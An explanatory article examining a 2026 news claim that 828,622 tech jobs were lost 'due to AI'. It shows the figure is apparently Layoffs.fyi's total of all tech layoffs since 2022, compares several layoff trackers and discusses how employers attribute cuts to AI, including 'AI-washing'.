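# The report of more than 800,000 tech jobs lost since 2022, and AI's part in the losses

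## The July 2026 report and what its number counts

Technology companies have laid off large numbers of workers since 2022, for business reasons rather than anything the workers did. The layoffs began mostly at startups, reached the biggest firms by the end of 2022, and were continuing in 2026. Over the same period, generative AI, which is software that produces text, images and program code on request, became an everyday office tool. Economists, executives and journalists disagree about how many of the layoffs it caused.

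Much of that argument relies on layoff trackers, running lists compiled from company announcements, news reports, official notices and tips. On 22 July 2026, IBTimes UK, the British edition of the news site International Business Times, published a news article by Niloy Chakrabarti titled *The Engineers Who Built AI Are Losing Their Jobs to It*. Citing the tracker Layoffs.fyi, Chakrabarti wrote that 828,622 tech workers had lost their jobs "due to AI" since 2022. According to the article's summary line, AI is displacing high-earning tech workers even as the industry's revenues grow. Displacement here means losing a job because AI does its tasks or lets fewer people do them. According to a subheading, the exceptions are semiconductor engineering (designing and making chips), cybersecurity and machine learning, where demand for workers remains strong.

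The headline ends with "More Than 800,000 Tech Jobs Lost Since 2022", which is correct as a rough total of layoffs. The opening paragraph, however, attributes all of those layoffs to a single cause. Chakrabarti was reporting a tracker's figure, not the result of a study, so whether that attribution is justified depends on what the tracker counts.

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, has run the Layoffs.fyi database since the Covid-19 pandemic began in March 2020. According to his *About Layoffs.fyi*, the database covers more than 4,400 layoff events at over 2,900 tech companies worldwide. Lee says it probably undercounts layoffs, since many go unreported or unverified.

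### Rebuilding 828,622

The site's front page, Lee's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, shows one total for each year from 2022 to 2026. The totals cover all tech layoffs and aren't broken down by cause. They change as Lee adds and corrects entries, but journalists have recorded them at various dates, which is enough to redo the sum.

*2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026) gives a total of 165,269 tech layoffs for 2022. TechTarget's *Tech sector layoffs explained* gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) gives the total for 2025.

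| Year | Employees laid off | Running total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165,269 | 165,269 | Semjonova |
| 2023 | 264,320 | 429,589 | TechTarget |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 582,511 | TechTarget |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 705,117 | Free Press Journal |
| 2026, to 22 July | 123,505 | 828,622 | What remains after subtraction |

If 828,622 is the sum of the front page's five totals, the tracker's 2026 total must have been about 123,505 on the day the article came out. That fits the counts reported before and after that date. People Matters (2026) reported around 120,000 by early July, and Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026) reported more than 124,000 for the first seven months.

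Lee revises the yearly totals, so the match might depend on picking convenient versions of them. Morris (2023), in *There’s only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster than right*, reported 153,160 for 2022 at the turn of the year. The count had risen to 164,744 in Zee Business' *Tech companies laid off 226,000 employees to date* (2023). An older passage kept in IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) has 164,969 for 2022 and 262,682 for 2023, the latter about 1,600 below the later figure. The total for 2025 rose from 122,549 on 19 December, in CRN's *The 10 Biggest Tech Company Layoffs Of 2025* (2025), to 124,201 in TechTarget's account from early 2026, then fell to 122,606.

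The revisions turn out to matter little. With 164,744 for 2022 and 122,549 for 2025, the remainder for 2026 is 124,087. With 165,269 and 124,201, it is 121,910. Either would be a believable reading of the tracker in late July. (The count for 2026 has itself gone down at least once: AlgeriaTech (2026) recorded 125,759 people at 264 companies on 6 August, while Free Press Journal recorded 123,305 people at 289 companies on 2 September. More companies and fewer people suggests that Lee lowered some large entry in between.)

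The 828,622 figure is almost certainly the total number of tech layoffs, for any reason, that Layoffs.fyi had recorded since the start of 2022. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but a separate count of AI layoffs would match that number only by a remarkable coincidence. Semjonova's description of the same running total two weeks later also supports the inference. Semjonova called it "total tech layoffs since 2022", listed changing budgets and wider economic trouble as causes alongside AI, and wrote that it could pass a million as early as 2027.

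### Why "due to AI" does not fit

Lee counts layoffs linked to AI on a separate page, the *AI Layoffs Tracker*. It covers layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether because the company wanted money for AI spending, gave people's work to AI, or ran into trouble after AI disrupted its market. Only giving people's work to AI is displacement in the ordinary sense. The tracker also includes companies that lay people off to pay for data centers, even if AI does none of those people's work.

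That page has figures only for 2024, 2025 and 2026, so it cannot be the source of a total that runs from 2022. The totals above come to 399,033 tech layoffs, for all reasons, from January 2024 to 22 July 2026. That is a rough upper limit on the number due to AI in that period, and it is less than half of 828,622.

How the words and the number came together is unknown. The AI page labels its live total "tech employees laid off due to AI", while the front page labels each of its totals "tech employees laid off". A reader moving between the pages could easily mix up the two labels.

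The dates are a further difficulty. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public, on 30 November 2022, with one month of the year left. Earlier that November, Meta cut 11,000 people, Twitter dismissed about half of its 7,500 staff after Elon Musk bought it, and Lyft cut almost 700, according to a list in Fortune (2023). When The Statesman published *853 tech firms lay off over 137,492 workers globally* (2022), the tracker had already counted 137,492 people at 853 companies, about five-sixths of its eventual total for 2022. The same article reports 233,483 layoffs since the start of the pandemic, which means roughly 96,000 of them happened in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

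Lee's explanation for the turn in 2022, as reported in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026), does not involve AI. The pandemic pushed work, shopping and socializing online, and tech companies hired heavily to meet the demand. Low interest rates made it cheap to raise money for growth. Both trends reversed in early 2022. Startups made most of the cuts at first, and larger companies followed late in the year and in early 2023.

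January 2023 was the worst month, with 75,912 layoffs according to Zee Business. By the end of that month, about nine weeks after ChatGPT's release, about 241,000 people had lost their jobs since the start of 2022, or 29% of the 828,622 total. It is hard to see how AI could have taken over more than a few of those jobs by then. It could still have played a part in some of the cuts, because some AI tools for programmers were on sale before ChatGPT, and a company can cut staff in expectation of what AI will do later.

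Even a count of layoffs that starts with ChatGPT's release does not establish their cause. In January 2026, the technology writer Anil Dash published such a count in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (Dash, 2026), but immediately added that these people had not lost their jobs because AI was now doing them. This is one insider's judgment rather than a measurement, but it shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same sort of total.

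The claim is also hard to reconcile with earlier coverage from the same outlet. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Take Over 50000 Jobs in 2025?* (2025) gave a much lower number in its title and attributed job cuts to a mix of AI and economic pressures. The 828,622 figure implies that AI took 122,606 tech jobs in 2025, well over twice as many. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI are also smaller. CFO Dive (2026) reported 101,743 across all US industries for the first half of 2026.

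Some of the 399,033 people laid off since January 2024 surely lost their jobs to AI, but the tracker's main totals don't show how many.

### Jobs cut and jobs lost

Take away the words "due to AI" and "828,622 tech jobs lost" can still mislead, because it sounds as if the industry has 828,622 fewer jobs than it had. The figure is one of gross job losses: all the jobs cut over a period, with nothing subtracted for hiring. The net employment change is the difference in the number of people employed between two dates, and for any company it works out as

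net change = hires − layoffs − other departures

If a firm lays off 1,000 people in a year, hires 1,200, and loses nobody else, its staff grows by 200, but a layoff tracker counts 1,000 layoffs. If another 300 people quit or retire, its staff shrinks by 100, and the tracker still counts 1,000. Calculating the net change in jobs requires the number of hires and other departures as well as the number of layoffs.

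Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off more than 1,000 people in 2022 but said at the time that its staff would still be larger than a year earlier, as Fortune reported. A layoff tracker records those job cuts but not the growth that came before them.

A layoff count can also understate how many jobs have disappeared. A company that stops replacing people who quit can lose a tenth of its staff without laying anyone off. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, it also closed 6,000 open roles, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff. A layoff count rightly excludes those 6,000 roles because nobody held them, but they are no longer available to people looking for work at Meta. If AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs, a layoff tracker will miss most of its effect on jobs.

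The phrase "828,622 tech workers" is also slightly misleading, because the yearly totals count layoffs, not individuals. A recruiter laid off by one startup in 2022 and by another in 2024 would count twice, and someone who found a better job within a month counts the same as someone still searching. Presumably somewhat fewer than 828,622 different people were laid off, and fewer still are out of work now.

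### Tech companies and tech occupations

"Tech worker" is the other loose term in the claim. Layoffs.fyi counts a layoff as a tech layoff if the employer is classed as a technology company, whatever the person's job was. Most readers will picture a programmer, and the headline suggests an even narrower group, engineers who built AI.

The count includes recruiters, salespeople, lawyers, office managers and customer-support agents who lose their jobs at large tech companies. TechTarget reports that the roles affected "go far beyond tech", and its examples include more than 4,000 customer-support roles that Salesforce, a maker of business software, eliminated in 2025. Uber's cuts in 2026 included its People and Places division, which handles personnel and offices, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026; a lakh is 100,000). Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January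 2026, by contrast, fell disproportionately on tech roles, according to TechTarget. The mix of roles varies by company, and the yearly totals do not break it down.

The count also leaves out tech jobs lost at employers that aren't tech companies, such as those of software engineers at banks and programmers at hospitals, insurers, retailers and government agencies. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) notes that the carmaker General Motors cut hundreds of information-technology jobs in May 2026. Whether a tracker includes those jobs depends on how its keeper classifies General Motors. The line between tech companies and others isn't obvious. According to Free Press Journal, the tracker's 2026 data include Lucid Motors, which also makes cars, and Zomato, which delivers restaurant meals.

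The table on Lee's AI page has columns for the company, number of employees, percentage, date and source, but not for occupation or pay. A senior engineer and a support agent each add one to the total. Evidence for the claim that AI is displacing well-paid engineers in particular would therefore have to come from records that show what people did and what they earned.

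## Layoff trackers: how the counts are made and why they disagree

Layoffs.fyi is one of at least six running counts of tech layoffs, and their totals for 2026 differ by tens of thousands. The people who compile them cannot see companies' personnel records. They rely on public sources that are often vague and sometimes contradict each other, so every total depends on many small decisions about what to enter.

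### How a layoff gets onto Layoffs.fyi

Lee started the list hoping to help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were hiring. Lee adds a layoff if the press has reported it, the company has announced it, or it can be verified some other way, and links each entry to a source. Lee puts accuracy ahead of completeness and so leaves out rumors. The front page also includes a request from Lee for readers to report missing layoffs, but under those rules a tip must be confirmed before it is added.

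Lee's published method does not define a tech company, explain what happens when a company gives no number, or describe how old entries are corrected. Tech is evidently a broad category, since the 2026 entries that Free Press Journal lists include a carmaker, a restaurant-delivery service, PayPal, the network-equipment maker Ericsson and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Keenable's *All 145 layoff records are here*, a machine-made index of part of the tracker, has a headcount for 98 records and none for the other 47. An entry with no headcount presumably adds nothing to the total. Lee does correct old entries, as the shifting yearly totals show.

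Microsoft's layoffs of July 2025 illustrate what can go wrong before a layoff is entered in a tracker. Fortune (2025) reports that on 2 July the company began sending layoff notices to thousands of workers in its Xbox video game business and other divisions, but did not give an exact total. The same day, Microsoft notified Washington State that it was laying off 830 workers tied to its Redmond headquarters. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to file such notices, known as WARN notices, before mass layoffs.

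Anyone keeping a tracker now had two records of the same layoff, an imprecise company-wide figure and an exact count for one site. The 830 people in Redmond were part of the company-wide cut, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Entering only the state notice would miss most of the layoff. WARNTracker's *7.1 million employees laid off from 36,237 companies from 1988 to 2025*, which draws on state notices, explains that they may come out before or after a public announcement and often cover small layoffs the press never reports. A startup that lays off eight people will usually leave neither kind of record.

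Trackers can also count a layoff years early. In November 2025, HP said it expected to cut between 4,000 and 6,000 jobs by the end of its 2028 fiscal year (Fortune, 2025). If a tracker enters 6,000 on the day of the announcement, it uses the top of the range and includes people who will still be working at HP in 2027. Some of them may quit before their jobs are cut, and HP may change its plans.

### Six counts compared

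The oldest of the other counts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs (outplacement). It publishes a monthly report on job cuts announced by US-based employers in 30 industries. Its *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) gives 149,023 technology cuts from January through July. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, describes the series in a guide as based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. CME Group also warns that the report mixes cuts planned for soon with cuts planned for much later, and doesn't separate layoffs from attrition (not replacing people who leave).

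TrueUp, a job search platform, counts people at tech companies who have been laid off or are included in announced cuts. CFO Brew reported its total as over 135,700 in mid-May, and *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reported it as 196,349 on 23 October. SkillSyncer counts layoffs using company announcements, filings with the US financial regulator, major news outlets and LinkedIn, but leaves out any reported only as a percentage. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) gives SkillSyncer's total for the first four months of the year as 100,443.

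The last two compilers combine other people's lists. TradingPlatforms, which connects customers with brokers, uses WARN databases, TrueUp, the news site TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi, according to HR Dive (2026). Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) gives TradingPlatforms' late-July total as 160,377. RationalFX, a foreign exchange comparison site, uses TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi, as LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) explains. Its first-quarter count was 78,557, according to Ben's Bites' *tech layoffs totaled 78,557 in Q1 2026*.

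Only three of the six have a published total for late July, so the table uses the nearest available date for the others. It also gives totals for 2025, which are easier to compare because they all cover the same twelve months.

| Tracker | 2026 total | 2025 total | Territory | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | about 123,500 (22 July) | 122,606 | Worldwide | Press, company announcements, verified tips |
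| Challenger | 149,023 (31 July) | 155,445 | US-based employers | Company announcements, state notices |
| TradingPlatforms | 160,377 (late July) | about 245,000 | Worldwide | WARN databases, TrueUp, TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi |
| TrueUp | 135,700 (mid-May); 196,349 (23 October) | about 246,000 | Worldwide | Reported layoffs and announced cuts |
| RationalFX | 78,557 (31 March) | 244,851 | Worldwide | TrueUp, TechCrunch, WARN databases, Layoffs.fyi |
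| SkillSyncer | 100,443 (30 April) | – | No limit given | Announcements, regulatory filings, press, LinkedIn |

Four of the counts can also be compared at the end of April. TrueUp recorded nearly 16,000 layoffs in the first half of May, so its count must have been about 120,000 when the month began. SkillSyncer had counted 100,443 and Challenger 85,411. Layoffs.fyi had passed 92,000 by 23 April, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff.

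The 2025 totals from TrueUp, TradingPlatforms and RationalFX agree to within 1%, but they aren't independent, because TradingPlatforms and RationalFX both take data from TrueUp. Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025* names TrueUp first among RationalFX's sources for that year. An article that cites all three totals may be citing one list three times. The two trackers don't simply copy TrueUp, though. TrueUp's figures imply about 101,000 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, well above RationalFX's 78,557. TrueUp's 2025 total is also twice Lee's, and including announced cuts doesn't obviously explain the gap, since Lee includes them too.

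Most of these compilers have something to sell, and a widely quoted layoff count is cheap advertising. Challenger sells outplacement and executive coaching, and TrueUp runs a job search platform. The link between layoffs and the business is harder to see for TradingPlatforms and RationalFX, and their most likely motive is publicity. Lee lets anyone use the Layoffs.fyi data for free with attribution, but the site's front page promotes Comprehensive.io, a salary-data service.

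None of this shows that anyone inflates the numbers. Challenger publishes falling totals as readily as rising ones, and its July report opens with the lowest monthly total in two years. The forecasts deserve more suspicion. In June, TradingPlatforms projected 306,193 tech layoffs for all of 2026, and about a month later it lowered that to 290,842. Both projections assume that layoffs will continue at the year's average pace so far, which is largely the result of a few huge announcements, mostly in the first months.

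### Large companies, large disagreements

Oracle, which sells database software and cloud computing, made the largest cuts of 2026, but trackers differ on how many jobs it cut. Layoffs.fyi listed close to 21,000 as of early September, according to Free Press Journal. TradingPlatforms listed 25,254 in June. Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) gives the TradingPlatforms figure as 25,754, while *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (IANS, 2026), which reported the tracker's latest count in August, gives 25,254. TrueUp listed 30,000, and SkillSyncer 30,254.

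The totals 25,254 and 30,254 each look like a round estimate plus the same exact figure, 254. If so, the compilers differ only in their estimates, by 5,000 people.

Lee's lower figure probably comes from Oracle's own accounts. Oracle disclosed in late June that its workforce had shrunk by 21,000 over the previous twelve months, and the entry on Layoffs.fyi matches that number. It is the most reliable of the four figures, but it measures the net change in employment rather than the number of layoffs. The twelve months also reach back into 2025, when Oracle had already begun cutting, so Lee's 2025 total may include some of the same layoffs.

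Cognizant, an IT services company, affects the totals even more. TradingPlatforms counts 15,000 layoffs there, predominantly in India, under a cost-cutting program called Project Leap. Free Press Journal's list of the largest Layoffs.fyi entries does not include Cognizant, although 15,000 layoffs would rank it third, behind Oracle and Amazon. In late July, TradingPlatforms' total was about 36,900 higher than that of Layoffs.fyi. If Layoffs.fyi has no large entry for Cognizant, then Cognizant and Oracle together account for just over half of the difference.

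Where a company gives a clear number, the trackers mostly agree. For Amazon, Layoffs.fyi had 17,267 and TradingPlatforms 17,094. Both had 10,400 for Meta.

### Why Challenger's US count is higher than a worldwide one

Challenger's tech total has been higher than Lee's worldwide total, even though Challenger counts only employers based in the United States. The gap was about 33,000 in 2025, when CME Group recorded 155,445 tech cuts for the full year, and about 25,000 by the end of July 2026. Challenger's total has kept growing since July. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 178,450 tech cuts through November, up from 153,536 by the same point in 2025.

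The gap would be even larger if both counts covered only American companies. RationalFX attributed 76.7% of its first-quarter layoffs to the United States. If the same share holds for Layoffs.fyi, only about 95,000 of its 123,500 layoffs were at American companies, about 54,000 fewer than Challenger counted.

"US-based employers" also includes jobs outside the United States, however. Challenger assigns each cut to the location given in the announcement, either the layoff site or the company's headquarters. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, which is based in Cincinnati, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio's count that month was 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, which has factories in many countries, must account for almost all of that increase. Challenger seems to have counted a worldwide plan that runs to 2030 as job cuts in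 Ohio in November 2026. If it treats tech companies the same way, its tech count includes many jobs abroad. That would explain why the count isn't far below a worldwide total, but not why it is higher.

Sector definitions make the gap harder to explain. Challenger has separate categories for financial technology, electronics and telecommunications, which together had 15,582 cuts through July. Lee counts at least some companies of those kinds as tech. Adding those cuts would raise Challenger's tech total to 164,605. Both compilers treat Amazon as a tech company, so its warehouses and shops don't explain the gap either. According to TechTarget, Amazon's 16,000 cuts made up most of Challenger's January tech count.

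At the end of April, Challenger's count was still roughly 7,000 below that of Layoffs.fyi. Challenger then recorded 38,242 tech cuts in May, according to CME Group, and another 15,503 in June. Layoffs.fyi grew by only about 28,000 between 23 April and early July, when People Matters put its total at around 120,000, which left Challenger about 19,000 ahead. Differences in definition apply every month, so they're unlikely to explain a swing of 26,000 in ten weeks. A few large announcements could easily explain it if Challenger counted them in full and Layoffs.fyi entered them at a lower figure or left them out.

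Cognizant is an obvious candidate, because it is based in New Jersey and so counts as a US employer. Challenger's total for New Jersey through July, 26,771 for all industries, is large enough to include 15,000 Cognizant jobs. Challenger's monthly report can't confirm that it does, because it breaks totals down by industry, state and reason, not by company. Oracle probably isn't the explanation. Challenger's tech count for March was 18,720, less than any other tracker's figure for Oracle alone, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Some of Oracle's cuts may be in Challenger's April count.

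Buyouts, in which a company pays people to leave voluntarily, can explain only a little of the disagreement. Challenger counted 9,819 buyouts across all industries through July, so the number in tech must be smaller.

Small layoffs could account for more of the gap. Challenger counts some very small cuts, such as 12 nursing jobs at a Bronx hospital system in its July report. State notices also give it exact numbers for some layoffs that Lee may have to enter without a number. But even if Cognizant and all the buyouts were part of the gap, about 29,000 of the 54,000 would remain, and it would take 290 layoffs of 100 people each to reach that total. Lee's whole list for 2026 had 289 companies in early September, so Lee would have to be missing about as many companies as the tracker records. That is a lot, though it is possible for a list that leaves out anything unverified.

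The most likely explanation is that large announced plans caused most of the 2026 gap, while small layoffs and those with no reported number added several thousand to it. Confirming this would require comparing the two lists company by company.

### Is the total since 2022 too high or too low?

Several errors push Lee's total up. The list can include every job cut in a multi-year plan on the day the company announces it, and the entry may stay unchanged if the company later cuts fewer jobs or lets people leave on their own. Early press estimates can be too high. The list can also count a layoff that comes in stages twice, once as a plan and again as each stage happens.

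Lee's list probably misses more layoffs than it overcounts. Lee expects it to be an undercount, and every other full-year total for 2025 in the table is higher, including the one restricted to US employers. If TrueUp's figure for 2025 is right, that year alone would add more than 120,000 layoffs to Lee's count. TradingPlatforms puts tech job losses since 2021 at over a million.

Unannounced layoffs are the hardest to allow for. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Fortune (2025) that announced job cuts understate the number of layoffs. The article compares 1,170,821 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 with roughly 1.7 million layoffs in a federal survey over the same period. That comparison greatly understates the gap, because the survey finds about 1.7 million layoffs in a single month. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* gives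 1.67 million for July 2026, when Challenger counted 33,429 announced cuts, or 2% as many. The survey covers every industry and includes temporary layoffs and people fired for poor performance, so this ratio can't be used to scale up the tech totals. Still, it suggests that announcements capture only a small part of ordinary job loss. Tech companies get more press attention than most employers, which should make their layoffs easier to find, at least at the large firms.

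The latest available Layoffs.fyi count, from 2 September 2026, was 123,305 tech layoffs for the year. With the four earlier years, that makes 828,422 since the start of 2022. This total is 200 lower than the one published on 22 July because Lee's downward revisions over the summer exceeded the new layoffs. Challenger recorded another 29,427 tech cuts from August through November. If the Layoffs.fyi count has stayed at about five-sixths of Challenger's, as it was in July, its total since 2022 had reached roughly 850,000 by the end of November.

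## The reasons employers give: how many cuts are put down to AI

Employers usually give a reason for layoffs. Challenger sorts the cuts it records by the reason given, and AI has been one of its categories since 2023. A layoff is AI-attributed if the company or the press puts it down to AI, whether or not AI now does the work.

### How Challenger assigns a reason

Challenger appears to give each cut only one reason. The 25 entries in the table of reasons in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) add up to 477,033, the total number of cuts announced from January through July. If a company blames AI, slow sales and past overhiring in the same memo, all its cuts presumably go under one heading. Some other headings, such as "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting", could easily include cuts in which AI played a part.

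Visa said it would cut 7% of its staff to become more efficient, and that AI would change how people there work. Challenger listed those cuts under AI in its July entries, although Visa was describing what it expected AI to do.

The other entry is for the 12 nurses at Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system, who worked in utilization review, checking whether patients need the care doctors order. Montefiore eliminated their jobs after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, and hospital leaders called that misleading. The hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses that heading for companies that name new technology as the main reason and only allude to AI.

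Challenger did not have to establish in either case whether software was doing the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count reflects what employers announce and isn't an independent measure of what drove each cut.

### The count from 2023 to November 2026

In the report covering November 2025, Blumenfeld put AI-attributed cuts since 2023 at 71,683, including 54,694 in 2025, which leaves 16,989 for 2023 and 2024 together. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* adds 142 for December, bringing the 2025 total to 54,836. The figures for 2026 come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the November release.

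| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| Total | 214,218 | 3,381,919 | 6.3% |

The news site's figures agree with Challenger's. Subtracting 142,393 from 214,218 leaves 71,825 for 2023 through 2025, the number the July report implies.

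Employers hardly mentioned AI as a reason for job cuts until the middle of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas found only 75 cuts explicitly attributed to it in the first half of that year. The year's total reached 10,375 by the end of August, according to its *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025), and September and October added about 38,000 more. In October AI was the second most cited reason, behind cost-cutting, according to the firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). In December employers attributed 142 cuts to AI.

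The count for 2026 has been just as uneven. The *Challenger Report May 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) gives AI's share for several months, Trading Economics and CME Group give the March and April numbers, and the *Challenger Report June 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) gives the June number. The January and February figures below are estimates from the shares and running totals.

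| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts that month |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–October, together | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers attributed more than 16 times as many cuts to AI in November as in October, so October's figure can't have been more than about 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts. Layoffs in general didn't fall in the same way. Employers announced 52,881 cuts in August, 58% more than in July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Even if all 8,688 AI-attributed cuts from August through October had fallen in August, AI's share would have halved from July to August.

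The swings must come largely from which companies announced cuts and how they explained them, since AI's ability to do office work didn't plunge between July and October and recover in November. A single month's figure, whether May's 40% or October's 3%, is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

### Set beside 828,622

By the end of July 2026, nine days after Chakrabarti's article, Challenger had counted 184,538 job cuts since 2023 that employers attributed to AI. That is 22% of 828,622, and the November total of 214,218 is 26%.

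Neither percentage is AI's share of tech layoffs. Challenger's number is too low for that comparison because it counts only US-based employers, but too high because it covers every industry. Challenger also began tracking AI as a reason only in 2023, a year after the count of 828,622 begins.

In August, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI-related cutting had been limited outside tech. The whole health-care sector had one entry under AI, for 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider. In November, however, tech companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, according to Blumenfeld, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI came from other industries. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger naming insurers and makers of consumer products. Much of the total is probably Procter & Gamble's plan to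 shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030, which CFi.CN describes as a move to automation. If so, the November rebound consists largely of factory and logistics jobs that still exist.

The timing of the cuts is a bigger problem for the "due to AI" claim than the total. About 70% of the 828,622 layoffs happened from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 and 2024, Lee recorded 417,242 tech layoffs worldwide, and US-based employers across all industries attributed 16,989 cuts to AI, about 4% as many. Some employers may have kept quiet about AI, but they would have had to do so on an enormous scale for AI to account for most of those layoffs.

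### Three kinds of AI layoff

Even an honest count of layoffs attributed to AI would overstate how many people AI has replaced, because only one of the three kinds of layoff on Lee's AI page involves replacing people with AI.

Some companies have cut jobs to fund investment in AI. Meta, for example, cut roles at Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, as it redirected resources toward AI, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). It might have made the same cuts to fund a different investment. Andy Challenger, quoted by CBS News (2026), said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing the money for them.

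Block, the payments company, is the clearest case of AI replacing workers, at least by its own account. It announced 4,000 layoffs in early 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed them to AI tools' growing ability to handle tasks that had required large teams, not to financial trouble (Sherman, 2026, *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026*).

For market disruption, Fortune (2024) cites Chegg, a homework-help site, and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Both cut staff after AI products undercut their businesses. AI caused those layoffs, but it didn't take over the work of a Chegg accountant, for example. Chegg needed fewer accountants because it had less business. This category sometimes overlaps with displacement. If students ask a chatbot for explanations that Chegg's staff used to write, AI has taken over that task, although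 outside the company.

Some cases don't fit any of the three well. Dropbox let people go to make room for new hires with AI skills, according to Fortune. That changes who works at the company but needn't reduce the number of jobs.

Challenger's AI category also mixes different kinds of cuts. HR Dive reported that Andy Challenger described tech companies as restructuring around AI, automating roles and moving budgets toward new capabilities. Only the automated roles are displacement in the sense used here, and it is unknown how many of the 112,713 cuts that Challenger listed under AI through July were of that kind.

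### From 20% to 56% in five months

Two worldwide estimates of AI's share of tech layoffs in 2026 differ widely. In March, RationalFX tied 9,238 of 45,363 layoffs to AI, or 20%. In August, TradingPlatforms counted AI as a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 layoffs, or 56%, according to *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026*.

Part of the difference is real change in what employers were saying between the two dates. Challenger's series is useful here because one firm compiled it throughout. Its monthly reports don't break AI-attributed cuts down by industry, but comparing them with all tech cuts gives a rough idea of the trend. In January and February there were 12,304 AI-attributed cuts and 33,330 tech cuts, a ratio of 37%. For January through July the ratio was 76%, about twice as high. If AI's share of tech layoffs doubled in the same way, RationalFX's 20% in March would have become about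 42% by the summer. That would leave 14 percentage points for differences in definition and coverage. (This is a crude calculation, since some of the AI-attributed cuts were outside tech and that portion may have changed too.)

The definitions could matter more than that. Challenger picks one reason for each cut, while TradingPlatforms asks only whether AI was a factor, a much easier condition to meet. The TradingPlatforms report discusses Monday.com, an Israeli maker of workplace software that cut about 620 jobs while restructuring around its "AI Work Platform". Reorganizing a company around an AI product it sells is different from giving people's work to AI.

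How a compiler classifies one or two large companies can also decide the result. Block alone made up 43% of RationalFX's AI-linked layoffs. Amazon, which cut 16,000 jobs in January, is not on the published list of companies with the most such layoffs. Its cuts could have been counted, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 to expect a smaller corporate workforce because of efficiency gains from AI. But after a first round of layoffs that autumn, he blamed "culture" and too many layers of management, and Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, judged that the January cuts did not appear to be directly due to AI automation. Had RationalFX counted them as AI-linked, its March figure would have been 56%, the same as TradingPlatforms' figure five months later.

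Oracle is a similar case. RationalFX listed 254 AI-related layoffs there in March, before the company's largest cuts. By August, TradingPlatforms' total included 25,254 Oracle layoffs. If TradingPlatforms counted all of them as AI-linked, removing them from that category would lower the AI-linked share of its total from 56% to 40%.

The share of layoffs attributed to AI probably rose between March and August, but its size depends largely on how strong a connection to AI the compiler requires. Any figure from a fifth to more than half is defensible for the same layoffs.

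### Why employers might overstate AI's part

Forrester, a market research firm, uses the term "AI-washing" for two practices, as Zillman explains. In the first, a company vaguely cites the rise of AI to justify layoffs it is making for other reasons. This is the usual meaning of the term, and the one that raises a question of honesty. In the second, a company lays people off prematurely because it expects efficiency gains from AI. The company may be sincere about its reason but wrong about what AI can do. These people do lose their jobs because of AI, though it isn't yet doing their work and may never do it.

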